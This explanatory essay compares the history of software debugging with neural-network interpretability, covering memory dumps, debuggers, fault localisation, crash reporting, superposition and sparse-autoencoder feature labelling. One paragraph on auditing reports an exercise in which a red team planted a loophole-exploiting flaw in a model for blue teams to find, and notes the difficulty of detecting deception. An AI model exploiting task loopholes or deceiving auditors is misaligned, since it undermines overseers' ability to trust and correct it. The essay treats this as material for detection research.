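# What neural network interpretability can learn from the history of software debugging

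## What does debugging mean for a program and for a neural network?

Debugging means finding out why a program failed and correcting the cause. Over about seventy years, programmers have built tools for it ranging from printouts of a computer's memory to systems that monitor software while the public uses it. Interpretability is a much younger field, whose researchers try to explain how a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns an input into an output.

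Debugging a neural network is similar enough to debugging a program that interpretability researchers borrow programmers' vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares its approach to reverse engineering, in which a programmer tries to turn a finished program back into readable source code. Reverse engineering is harder than everyday debugging because the programmer doesn't have the source code. Researchers who study neural networks face the same difficulty, since no source code for a network's behaviour exists.

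### A program and its state

Source code is text that a person writes in a programming language. The three lines below are in the language C and come from *Diving into Assembly*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Systems*. They define a function, `adder2`, that takes a whole number and returns that number plus two.

```
int adder2(int a) {
    return a + 2;
}
```

A processor cannot run this text until a compiler translates it into machine code. Dive into Systems' *Under the C* explains that this means rewriting it in the instruction set of one particular kind of processor. For `adder2`, the compiler produced seven instructions, totaling fifteen bytes. The instruction that does the adding consists of the three bytes `83 c0 02` and is stored at memory address `400530` (both written in base sixteen). In readable form it is `add $0x2, %eax`, which adds 2 to the value in the register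 `eax`, a small storage unit on the processor.

The name `a` does not appear in those fifteen bytes. The compiler assigned the variable a location in memory, four bytes below the address in another register, and the instructions refer only to that location.

Suppose the program calls the function with the number 40 and is paused just before the addition. The register `eax` and the memory location for `a` both hold 40, and the instruction pointer, another register, holds `400530`, the address of the next instruction. One step later, `eax` holds 42 and the instruction pointer holds `400533`. All the values in memory and registers at a given moment make up the program state. The state changes with every step and every input, while the machine code here stays the same from run to run. The values in the state are also unlabeled. A program may treat a register's contents as a number or as an address,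 but Dive into Systems points out that the register itself does not distinguish between the two.

A puzzle from the same textbook shows why programmers need to see a program's state. A program calls one function that stores 40 in a local variable. It then calls a second function, which declares a variable `a`, never gives it a value, and returns `a + 2`. Nothing in the source code suggests a particular answer, yet on most 64-bit machines the program prints 42 every time. Both functions keep their variable at the same memory location, which still holds 40 when the second function reads it. The missing assignment causes the failure, a meaningless answer, and the evidence connecting the two is in the program state.

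### A language model and its activations

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and the text is split into them before the model processes it. Moonshot's model card *Kimi K3* describes one of the largest models whose weights anyone can download, and that model's list has about 160,000 tokens. Nearly all current language models use some form of the transformer design.

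The model looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers (7,168 in Kimi K3). At first, the vector encodes little more than which token it is. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, so a token's vector at any depth is the sum of its starting vector and all the updates so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Elhage and colleagues observe that information in it persists until a later layer actively removes it.

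A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens using several units called heads, which work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector of every token up to and including the current one by a grid of numbers to extract some information. It then takes a weighted average of the results, giving more weight to tokens it scores as more relevant to the current one. Finally, it multiplies this average by a second grid and adds the result to the current token's vector. This can give the vector for "it" information about the noun that "it" refers to. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token's vector separately. It consists of many units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the total. After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by another grid to get a score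 for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

Activations are the numbers the network computes for one particular input, such as the entries of the token vectors and the outputs of the neurons. Weights are the numbers in the grids, which stay fixed from one input to the next. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. Its 93 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers imply roughly 667,000 activations per token in the shared memory alone, so a thousand-token document produces over 600 million. These activation counts are rough, because Kimi K3 passes results between layers in a more elaborate way than the standard design, as Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Its successor K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, has the same number of layers.

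No person chooses the weights. They start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them to make a large body of existing text as probable as possible under the model (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The training program runs the model on a passage and checks what probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If "Obama" follows "Barack" and the model gave "Obama" a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 50%, it would be about 0.7. The program then uses calculus to find whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss. It nudges all the weights in those directions and repeats the process on more text.

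Training can produce something as simple as a stored pair of words. Elhage and colleagues found that the most direct route through a transformer, from the first lookup to the output scores, often encodes facts such as "Obama" following "Barack". Training can also produce a small algorithm that nobody programmed. In models with two layers of attention, Elhage and colleagues found heads that search the earlier text for the current token and copy whatever came after it.

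Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because someone programmed it to, whereas nobody can say precisely why a model chose one word over another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) likewise says that the strategies a model learns in training are inscrutable to its developers. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah (2023) describes a difference in how the two are made. A software team starts with a goal, writes source code and compiles it into a program, whereas training goes directly from a goal to the weights, without source code.

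### Olah's correspondence

*Visualizing Weights* (2021) compared a network's weights to compiled assembly instructions. In June 2022, Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked on interpretability at Google and OpenAI, extended the comparison to the other parts of a running program in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The middle column of the table below adds the example from above.

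| Ordinary program | In `adder2` | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Program binary (machine code) | The fifteen bytes | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | The 64-bit processor that runs them | Architecture: the arrangement of layers and the operations in them |
| Program state, or memory | Contents of memory and registers just before the addition | Activations |
| Variable, or memory location | The place that holds `a` | Feature: a neuron, or a direction in the activations |

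A feature, in the last row, is a pattern in the activations that stands for one concept, such as "this image contains a car". Sometimes a single neuron represents it. More generally, a feature is a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions among many neurons' activations, and it is active to the extent that the current activations match those proportions. Olah concedes that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to give.

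One way to learn what a function does is to try every input. This is feasible for `adder2`, whose 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values. A language model has far too many inputs for this, since Kimi K3's vocabulary allows about 10^52 prompts of ten tokens. But anyone who can read `a + 2` knows what it does to every input without running it, because the code is a short description of a very large table of inputs and outputs. The weights of a network are also a finite description of everything it will do, so a person who could read them would not need to test every input either.

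Even realistic inputs vary in far too many ways, though considering only those would rule out most strings of ten tokens, which are gibberish. Olah was once invested in that approach but changed his mind because an arbitrary object could enter a natural photograph from any side of the frame. The same surely holds for text.

To understand the weights, however, researchers must first understand the activations they connect. The statement `y = x + 5` means nothing to a reader who does not know what `x` and `y` are. A reverse engineer starts with a long run of bytes with no names, and must work out where each variable begins and ends and what it represents before the instructions make sense. Weights pose the same problem because a weight specifies only how strongly one activation affects another. In Olah's example from an image recognition network, a grid of weights between two unidentified neurons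 is uninformative. Once researchers know that the first neuron responds to a dog's head facing right and the second to a dog's head joined to a neck, they can see that the weights excite the second neuron when the head is on the correct side. Olah therefore regards dividing the activations into separately understandable pieces as arguably the central task of the field.

Neurons would be convenient units to study, much as bytes are in a computer's memory, and some neurons do correspond to single concepts. But many respond to several unrelated things, which researchers attribute to superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

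Good names may also not be enough. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) trained a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million weights, then rewrote it as about 331 million direct connections between identifiable parts such as tokens, features and output scores. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to the output scores favours "utions", as if to complete a word, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection is a side effect of fitting many connections into a narrow shared memory, and other parts of the network usually outweigh it. An engineer who finds `add $0x2` on the path a program takes can be certain that the program adds two, but a large weight between two well-understood features doesn't justify the same confidence, even in a model about a million times smaller than Kimi K3.

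Reverse engineers rarely try to recover a whole program, according to *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda's notes on a conversation with Itay Yona, an expert in the field. They guess which part matters, find it, and ignore the rest. To get past a program's demand for a serial number, for example, they look for the code that displays the "incorrect number" message and work backwards from there. This is somewhat encouraging for interpretability, but Yona's approach depends on software representing its inputs in standard, recognisable ways, and Nanda notes that finding the representations in a network is itself very hard.

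### Debugging and auditing

The serial-number trick also depends on having a symptom to start from, which distinguishes debugging from auditing. In debugging, the programmer reproduces a known failure, reduces the input to the smallest case that still fails, inspects the state, and can stop once an explanation accounts for the failure and a correction removes it. An auditor examines whether a system behaves acceptably and must justify the verdict, but may have no known failure and so no obvious place to begin. An auditor who finds nothing still has to show that a fault would probably have turned up if there had been one.

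Olah's argument therefore matters more to an auditor than to a programmer chasing one wrong answer. The programmer can get by with understanding one part of the network. An auditor who wants to vouch for the network's behavior on untested inputs needs a description that covers those inputs, which is much harder to produce. Testing is weakest when the suspected fault is deception. Amodei compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking a suspected terrorist whether they are one.

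Amodei also describes an exercise that falls between the two activities. A "red team" at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively. The result is encouraging, though the blue teams could infer from their assignment that there was something to find, an advantage most auditors lack.

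The people with the strongest reasons to audit a model are often non-specialists, meaning people without research training in machine learning. Regulators usually are, as are doctors and loan officers who work with a model's output and people whose applications it rejected. Even a professional programmer may be a non-specialist. Amodei mentions that the law already requires mortgage lending decisions to be explainable, which keeps opaque models out.

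Suppose a company uses a language model to score résumés. Several applicants who had taken a year or two off work to raise children or recover from an illness received low scores, and the hiring manager suspects that the model penalises career gaps. Explaining one of those scores would be debugging, while establishing how the model treats gaps in general, including in future résumés, would be an audit.

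## How did each generation of debugging tools change who could diagnose a failure?

The first programmers diagnosed their own failures and had not expected to spend much time on it. Maurice Wilkes led the Cambridge team that built EDSAC, one of the first computers to keep its program in memory. In May 1949, EDSAC's second program, meant to print a table of prime numbers, did not work. A correct version ran two days later, according to *The Discovery of Debugging* (Cox, 2008), and Wilkes soon realised that he would spend much of the rest of his life looking for mistakes in his own programs. His first substantial program had 20 mistakes in 126 lines, according to Dr. Dobb's Journal (1999). Some were slips in punching the paper tape, such as a V in place of a U.

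Stanley Gill, who began research in the same laboratory that autumn, studied the problem. In 1951 he published a paper on diagnosing programming mistakes and used it as a chapter of his doctoral thesis, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives. He and two colleagues also described the laboratory's methods in a textbook.

Most computers of the time had a button that executed one instruction at a time, and many had screens that showed the contents of memory. The 1957 edition of *The Preparation of Programs for an Electronic Digital Computer*, by Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill, advises against hunting for errors this way because it was slow and machine time was scarce. It recommends letting the program run and studying a printed record afterwards. In the "post-mortem" method, the operator waited for the machine to stop, then loaded a small program that printed part of the memory. A refined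 version read the original program in again and printed only the locations whose contents had changed.

The same chapter describes early forms of most later tools. A break-point order stopped the program at a chosen place if the operator had pressed a key on the control desk. A check-point subroutine printed selected values whenever the program reached certain places, then let it continue. A trace printed a letter for each instruction as the machine carried it out, so the programmer could find exactly where the sequence went wrong. Programmers could also add their own instructions to print a symbol at the start of each stage. The basic ideas of debugging were in use by 1957, and much of what came later made them usable by people who knew less about the machine.

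### Memory dumps

A memory dump is a copy of a program's state that someone can inspect later, often after a crash. At MIT in 1951, when a program crashed, the Whirlwind computer displayed its memory on a screen in octal (base eight). A camera automatically photographed the screen onto microfilm, and the programmer got the film the next morning (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, 2009).

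To see what reading a dump involved, suppose a hospital runs a program every night that prints the average waiting time at each clinic, dividing the total waiting time by the number of patients. On 3 April it stops at the eye clinic because the patient count is zero, although the clinic saw 31 patients that day. The clinic's new software has started writing dates with the day first, so the hospital's program reads 03/04 as 4 March and discards all 31 visits because they seem to belong to another day.

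On an imaginary early computer, two rows of the dump might look like this:

```
0414   201522  241530  201522  561523
1520   000037  000005  000000  000000
```

The number on the left is the address of the first value in the row, and the other three values are at the next three addresses. The control panel shows that the machine stopped at address 0417, which holds the last value in the first row, `561523`. On this computer, 56 means "divide" and the remaining digits give the address of the number to divide by. Address 1523 is at the end of the second row and holds zero.

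This explains the crash but not why the count was zero. Address 1520 in the dump holds the number of visits the program read. Its value is 37 in octal, which is 31 in decimal, so the program read 31 visits and counted none of them. But to find this clue, the programmer has to know what address 1520 is for, and the full dump has thousands of other values, many of them also zero.

The computer only had to copy its memory when it stopped, but the programmer had to prepare much more in advance. IBM (1961) told users of its 1620 computer to produce flow charts, a table of the addresses of data and subroutines, a listing of the program with its machine-code translation, and sample input with the expected output. They were to do this before testing, partly so that another programmer could understand the program. A colleague of the hospital's programmer could use these documents to work out the failure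 from the dump, but without them even an expert on the computer would have to reconstruct what each address meant.

Dumps had the lasting advantage that nobody needed to guess beforehand where the error would be. A break-point or an extra print instruction helps only if the programmer has some idea of where to put it.

### FLIT and DDT

Many programmers were not in the room when their programs failed. Kotok's *DEC Debugging Tape* (1964) describes the usual procedure, in which programmers submitted a program and later received listings, a dump, perhaps a map of the addresses, and a few remarks about what had gone wrong. According to DEC's *PDP-8 DDT Programming Manual*, the remarks came from the computer operator. The operator could supply evidence about a failure without understanding the program. A programmer who was present could also watch the console lights and the tapes moving, but still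 had to go away to make corrections.

In 1959, Thomas Stockham and Jack Dennis wrote a program at MIT that let programmers examine other programs from the TX-0 computer's Flexowriter typewriter. They named it Flexowriter Interrogation Tape (FLIT). A July 1960 MIT memo, listed by the online archive Bitsavers, calls it a "symbolic utility program", meaning that programmers could use names instead of addresses. In 1961, people at MIT adapted it for the PDP-1, a computer made by DEC, and called this version DEC Debugging Tape (DDT).

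At a computer with DDT, the hospital's programmer could type `cnt/`, the name of the count followed by a slash. DDT would look up the name in the symbol table, which links names to addresses, and type the value stored at that address, 0. Typing `vis/` would show the number of visits the program had read, 37, still in octal. The programmer could then set a breakpoint at the instruction that discards a visit, run the program again, and look at the date it was about to reject.

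The programmer could also try a correction immediately. DEC explains that users could change the program in memory and, if the change worked, punch it onto a tape to load the next time, instead of retranslating the whole program after each error.

All this required someone to save the symbols when translating the program, and the person at the typewriter still had to understand machine instructions. DEC expected users to have a printed listing of the program and its symbols with them. DDT therefore mainly helped people who could already read a dump, by letting them test several explanations in one sitting instead of waiting for a new printout after each attempt. It also helped their colleagues somewhat, since the meaning of `cnt` is easier to guess than that of 1523. But DDT made diagnosis depend on getting time at the machine, which many users of large computers did not have.

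*On-line debugging techniques* (Evans and Darley, 1966) surveyed on-line debugging tools for a conference in San Francisco. By 1971, when DEC published *DDT-10*, a manual for one of the later versions of DDT, the company offered DDT for all its computers and on-line debugging had spread throughout the industry.

### Source-level debuggers

As more people wrote programs in languages such as Fortran and C, fewer of them knew the machine instructions their compilers produced. A source-level debugger shows them the lines they wrote instead of those instructions. One of the best-known early examples is dbx, which Mark Linton developed for Unix at the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1980s.

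If the hospital's program is in C, a source-level debugger can show that it stopped in the function `average_wait`, at this line:

```
average = total / count;
```

The programmer types `print count` and gets 0. Another command lists the function calls that led to this line. The programmer can then stop the program where it loads the visits and print one of the dates. The month is 3 and the day is 4, but the hospital is processing visits from 3 April.

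More people can now diagnose the failure, because they no longer need to know the computer's instructions, how it stores a date, or octal. A new team member who didn't write the program can do it, but they still have to read C and know enough about the hospital to find a visit from a month ago suspicious. The compiler must also have saved a record of which instructions came from which line and where each variable is, and the debugger needs the matching source code, so it doesn't help a clinic manager who has only the finished program.

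*On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers* (2018) points out that engineers using source-level debuggers still have to choose which parts of a program to examine and deduce the fault from what they observe. Many professionals add print statements instead, much as EDSAC's programmers did.

Print statements are a sensible way to diagnose the hospital's failure. One line that prints the date of each visit would produce 31 copies of "4 March". The programmer doesn't have to learn new commands, and the output shows every visit instead of one moment in the program's run. Wilkes and colleagues predicted in 1957 that the simplest methods would be the most popular and warned against making diagnostic routines too complicated. But the programmer has to know where to put the print statement, which is often the hardest part.

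### Automated fault localisation

Researchers have also tried to automate the step of deciding where to look. Fault localisation tools point to the lines of a program most likely to have caused a failure. If these tools worked well, less experienced programmers should benefit a lot, since they have the most trouble with this step.

One such tool, Tarantula, compares the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing tests. A line's score is the share of failing tests that ran it, divided by the sum of that share and the share of passing tests that ran it. Suppose the hospital has ten tests, one of which fails. The line that discards a visit runs in the failing test and in two of the nine passing ones, so its score is 1 / (1 + 2/9), or about 0.82. The line that reads the date runs in all ten tests, so its score is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. Tarantula therefore ranks the line that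 discards visits above the one that misreads the date. The ranking is a useful hint, but the programmer still has to work out why the program discarded valid visits.

Parnin and Orso's 2011 paper *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* tested whether Tarantula's rankings help in practice. In the main experiment, 24 graduate students, some of whom had worked in industry, had up to 30 minutes for each of two faults. One fault made a square block in a version of Tetris move upwards when the player rotated it. The other made NanoXML, a program of about 4,400 lines for reading structured text files, reject a valid file. One group had Tarantula's list for Tetris and ordinary debugging tools for NanoXML, and the other had the reverse.

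On Tetris, students with the list took 12 minutes 42 seconds on average, and those without it took 14 minutes 14 seconds. Neither this difference nor the one on NanoXML, the harder task, was statistically significant. But among the ten students who completed both tasks, those with the list solved Tetris in 8 minutes 51 seconds and those without it in 14 minutes 28 seconds, a significant difference. This result calls for some caution because Parnin and Orso selected this small group based on how well its members had done. However, an earlier trial had also found a significant benefit on Tetris.

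The way the students used the list is more informative than their times. Ten students who left usable records clicked on the faulty line. Only one of them stopped using the tool then, and the other nine continued for another ten minutes on average. Seeing the right line was evidently not enough to recognise the mistake. Students who completed neither task mostly went through the list in order, while the others jumped around in it, looking for lines that fitted their own ideas about the cause.

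Parnin and Orso then tested another ten students and changed the rankings that some of them saw. They moved the faulty line in NanoXML from 83rd place to 16th, and the one in Tetris from 7th to 35th. Neither change had a significant effect, although with so few students only a large effect would have been detectable. Many students wanted the list to include variable values and some explanation of why each line was there.

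The tool may have had a benefit that the times do not measure. Several students without it made the Tetris block behave correctly by working around the fault, which was a wrong setting for the number of ways the block can be turned. Nobody who used the list to fix the fault relied on a workaround.

That evidence comes from only two faults and a few dozen students, but later research points in a similar direction. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) summarise controlled studies in which fault localisation did not help non-expert developers fix faults faster, and one in which it weakened programmers' ability to detect faults. Experts and developers in industry can fix faults faster with it, so these tools, at least in the form of a ranked list, seem to have been most useful to the people who least needed help.

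### Traces and observability

The hospital's failure began in the clinic's software, which the hospital's programmers may never have seen. A debugger attached to their own program would show them the wrong date but not where it came from. For failures that cross from one program to another, engineers use traces, which are records of the steps a computation took. A trace of the report might contain the following:

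| Step | Visits in | Visits out | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye clinic sends the day's visits | – | 31 | Clinic software updated that afternoon |
| Hospital program reads the dates | 31 | 31 | All dates read as 4 March |
| Hospital program keeps visits from 3 April | 31 | 0 | |
| Hospital program calculates the average | 0 | – | Error: division by zero |

Someone who can't program could do much of the diagnosis with this. A clinic manager would notice that 31 visits went into the third step and none came out, and would know that the clinic had not sent visits from 4 March. The manager might also remember that the date format had changed with the update.

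The trace is clear only because an engineer decided beforehand to record the number of visits, the dates and the software version. If the programs had recorded only how long each step took and whether it succeeded, the table would show an error in the last step but not its cause. A dump requires less foresight because it includes everything in memory, whether or not anyone thought it would matter.

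To diagnose failures they did not anticipate, engineers record many details about each request a system handles, so that they can search and group those details later. This gives them observability, the ability to work out what is happening inside a running system from the signals it emits. Charity Majors, a co-founder of the company Honeycomb, argues that the best debugger on a team with older monitoring tools tends to be the engineer who has been there longest, while on a team with good observability it tends to be the most curious one.

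Majors has a commercial interest in this claim because Honeycomb sells an observability tool. The claim is based on experience with engineering teams rather than a controlled comparison, but it is still plausible. A veteran may remember that the report failed after a clinic update two years ago. A newcomer with detailed records can find the same connection by grouping the failed reports by software version. But both are engineers at the hospital with permission to search its records. The claim concerns which engineers can diagnose a failure and has little bearing on whether anyone else can.

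### Crash reports from the public

Microsoft involved the public in debugging through Windows Error Reporting, a system that collects information about crashes from users' computers. Most users only had to answer a yes-or-no question. Glerum and colleagues, who worked on the system, report that it had been in use since 1999 and covered about a billion machines by 2009.

Suppose the hospital's program runs on Windows and crashes in front of a clerk. Windows shows a prompt to send an error report, with "no" as the default. If the clerk agrees, the computer first sends a short label with details such as the program's name, its version and the position of the instruction that failed. Microsoft's servers group reports with the same label into a "bucket", which ideally contains every report of one bug and no reports of any other. For more than 90% of reports, the computer sends nothing more because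 Microsoft already has enough data on that bug.

If the servers need more information, they request a minidump, a short memory dump containing the registers, the chains of function calls and small parts of memory. A program with about 500 rules then tries to identify the responsible function. It skips functions that its developers know are never the root cause, such as the one that copies memory, and gives less weight to evidence from computers with faulty hardware. If the bug is still unclear, programmers can request fuller dumps from the next computers that crash in the same way. One team collected 100,000 dumps for a single bucket.

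Such numbers can reveal causes that don't appear in any individual dump. Glerum and colleagues describe many crashes that seemed to come from a part of Windows itself. In 96% of the reports, the computer was running a particular driver (a program that operates a device) from another company. The driver was much less common among Windows computers in general, so Microsoft contacted the company, which found the bug in its own code. Similarly, the supplier of the hospital's program could discover that the program crashed only at hospitals with the new clinic software, even if no clerk had mentioned the update.

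Glerum and colleagues found that, across Windows and six other Microsoft products, programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug reported automatically by the system than one reported directly by a person. They attribute this to the content of the reports, because the system records the program's internal state, whereas people describe the symptoms they see. Priorities may also have contributed, since every Microsoft product team had to reduce these automatic reports before a release, and crashes are easier to confirm than many of the problems people write in about. The ratio therefore does not isolate how much internal state helps. Still, programmers working on Windows Vista fixed 5,000 bugs that the system found in test versions, after other tools had already helped them find more than 100,000.

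The reporting system also helped users fix crashes without needing to know what had gone wrong. In 2009, 47% of reports about crashes in the core of Windows led to a message directing the user to a software update. In February 2007, a piece of malware made part of Windows crash repeatedly, and the system received almost 1.2 million reports of it a day. Within three days of Microsoft releasing a remedy, the number fell below 100,000 a day.

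Sending a dump can also expose patient information held in the hospital program's memory, which the clerk may not realize. Microsoft's system had no reliable way to find and remove personal details from the memory it collected, so Microsoft collected only a small amount, asked for consent and restricted what its staff could do with the data.

The ability to diagnose failures spread beyond Microsoft, but mainly to other programmers. More than 700 outside companies used the system, and Microsoft gave their programmers free access to reports about their own products. The clerk could send evidence and receive a fix, but had no part in working out the cause.

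The system also depends on the computer recognising a failure, such as a crash, a failed installation or a program that stops responding for five seconds. If the hospital's program had discarded only 30 of the 31 visits, it would have printed a wrong average with no error message, unless a programmer had written a check for missing visits. The applicants whose résumés received low scores have the same problem. The model that scored their résumés did not crash, so no dialog appeared, and any record of what it computed is on someone else's computers.

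## Can the parts of a network be given reliable names?

If the rejected applicants obtained a complete record of what the model computed while scoring their résumés, they would have a dump of hundreds of millions of unlabeled activations. The hospital's programmer could look up address 1520 in the program's documentation, but the network has none, so researchers have to work out what its parts stand for and name them. Anyone who relies on those names in an audit needs to know how often they are wrong.

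### Names in compiled software

Names in software are reliable because the compiler records them while it still has the source code. The simplest record is the symbol table, which for `adder2` contains the function's name and the address of its first instruction, `400526`. Source-level debuggers need more detail, which they get on Linux and several other systems from DWARF, a standard format for debugging information.

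DWARF includes a line table, which links machine instructions to lines of source code. For `adder2` it would look roughly like this:

| Instructions from this address on | Source line |
|---|---|
| `400526` | 1: `int adder2(int a) {` |
| `40052d` | 2: `return a + 2;` |
| `400533` | 3: `}` |

If the program stops at `400530`, the debugger finds the last entry at or before that address, `40052d`, and shows line 2. DWARF also has an entry for each variable. The entry for `a` contains its name, its type and its location, which is four bytes below the address in a certain register. When the programmer types `print a`, the debugger calculates the location and prints the number stored there.

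This works well as long as each variable stays in one place. Optimising compilers rearrange a program to make it faster, and they often move or remove variables. With ordinary optimisation settings, a compiler shortens `adder2` to two instructions and never stores `a` in memory, because it can add 2 directly in the register where `a` arrives. DWARF can handle a variable that moves by giving a different location for each range of addresses. If the value no longer exists anywhere, the debugger prints `<optimized out>`.

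It is worse when the debugger shows the right name with the wrong value. Suppose the compiler keeps the hospital program's `count` in a register while the program goes through the visits, and writes it to memory only at the end. A debugger that looks in memory halfway through will show 0, even if the program has already counted 15 visits. John Hennessy called such variables "noncurrent" in *Symbolic Debugging of Optimized Code* (1982), and worked out how a debugger could detect them and sometimes recover the value the programmer expects.

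Compilers still lose track of variables. *Where Did My Variable Go?* (Assaiante, D'Elia and colleagues, 2023) compiled artificial test programs with two popular compilers, GCC and LLVM, and looked for variables that a debugger should have been able to show but couldn't. Developers confirmed that some of these gaps were bugs. Others may be unavoidable, but it is hard to tell which, because there is no reference version showing how much of the state an optimised program should preserve.

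### Names that someone has to guess

Many software publishers remove the debugging information before they release a program, which makes the file much smaller. A reverse engineer can still run such a "stripped" program through a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into something like C. But the decompiler has to make up the names. Ghidra, a free decompiler, might call a function `FUN_00400526` and its input `param_1`.

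These names are uninformative, but nobody would mistake `param_1` for an explanation. Researchers have trained neural networks to suggest better ones. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2022) reports that one such system, DIRTY, recovered the programmer's original name about two-thirds of the time. That is useful, but a plausible wrong name can be worse than none. If a tool labelled the hospital's count of accepted visits `total_visits`, a reader who saw a zero there would conclude that the clinic had sent no data and stop looking at the code that discarded it.

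Chen and colleagues could measure how often DIRTY was right because they started with programs whose names they knew, then removed those names. Researchers who name the parts of a neural network have no correct names to compare against, so they can only check whether a name predicts how the part behaves.

### Superposition

Neurons are the obvious parts to name, since a network has a definite list of them, but many are hard to name because they seem to do several unrelated jobs, which researchers call polysemanticity. The most famous example is a neuron in the image recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata revisits it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

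For several years the leading explanation was superposition. A small example shows how overlapping features could outnumber the neurons that store them. Suppose a résumé model has only two neurons for three features, and represents each feature as a fixed combination of the two:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Career gap | 1 | 0 |
| Nursing degree | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Speaks Spanish | −0.5 | −0.87 |

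A passage that contains the career-gap feature at strength 2 gives the activations (2, 0). The next layer can compute each feature's strength by multiplying each activation by the feature's number for that neuron and adding the results. This gives 2 for the career gap and −1 for each of the others. If the network treats negative results as zero, it recovers the correct strengths, and three features fit into two neurons.

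If the passage mentions both a career gap and a nursing degree at strength 2, however, the activations are about (1, 1.74), and the same calculation gives only 1 for each because the features interfere with one another. Superposition is practical only when few of the overlapping features are present at once. This is often true of language, since most passages mention neither nursing nor Spanish. Superposition also makes the neurons hard to name. Neuron 1 responds to all three features, and no sensible word covers a career gap, a nursing degree and Spanish.

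### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, researchers have to separate the features before they can name them. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two parts. The encoder takes the activations *x* and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

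*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

Here *W*ₑ is a grid of weights, *b*ₑ is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

Each column of *W*_d is one feature's direction, like a row of the table above. Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce the following loss, averaged over many millions of tokens:

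loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The part before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each original activation and its rebuilt version. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The constant λ sets the trade-off between the two.

The penalty is needed because a large dictionary usually offers many ways to rebuild the same activations. In the example, (2, 0) can be rebuilt exactly from a career gap at strength 2, or from a career gap at strength 3 plus the other two features at strength 1 each, because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the simpler one. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths, since a strength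 of 1.95 gives a slightly lower loss than the correct value of 2. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

Real dictionaries are far larger. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes one with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B. The approach assumes that features are directions that add together and that few are active at once. The loss rewards short descriptions, but it doesn't measure whether the network itself uses the same features.

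### Writing the labels

The autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers run the original model on a large collection of text and save the passages where the feature was most active. They give these to a language model, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what the passages have in common. To test the description, they can give it to another model along with new passages and have that model predict where the feature will be active.

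The website Neuronpedia publishes the results on a page for each feature. A typical page has the automatic label, the passages with the highlighted tokens, a chart of how often the feature is active at each strength, and the output tokens that it makes more or less likely. The page resembles an entry in a symbol table, but it also includes the evidence for the name. A regulator who knows nothing about autoencoders can read twenty passages and decide whether "career gaps" describes them fairly.

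The top passages can be misleading, though, because they show only where the feature is strongest. Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 passages from real résumés and checks the label "career gaps" against all of them:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Passage mentions a career gap | 30 | 10 |
| Passage does not mention one | 20 | 940 |

The feature is active in 30 of the 40 passages that fit the label, so the label's precision is 75%. The feature is active in 50 passages altogether, and 30 of them fit the label, so its recall is 60%. The label's predictions are correct for 970 of the 1,000 passages, an accuracy of 97%. This figure is high mainly because the feature is inactive in most passages, and a label that fitted none of them would still score 95%.

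The auditor should be most interested in the errors. If the 20 unexplained passages are mostly about short contracts, the feature may stand for unstable employment in general, and a low score for someone with a career gap might be part of a wider pattern. The 10 passages where a gap did not activate the feature suggest the model represents some gaps in another way. An auditor who switched the feature off and saw no change in those applicants' scores could wrongly conclude that their gaps did not matter.

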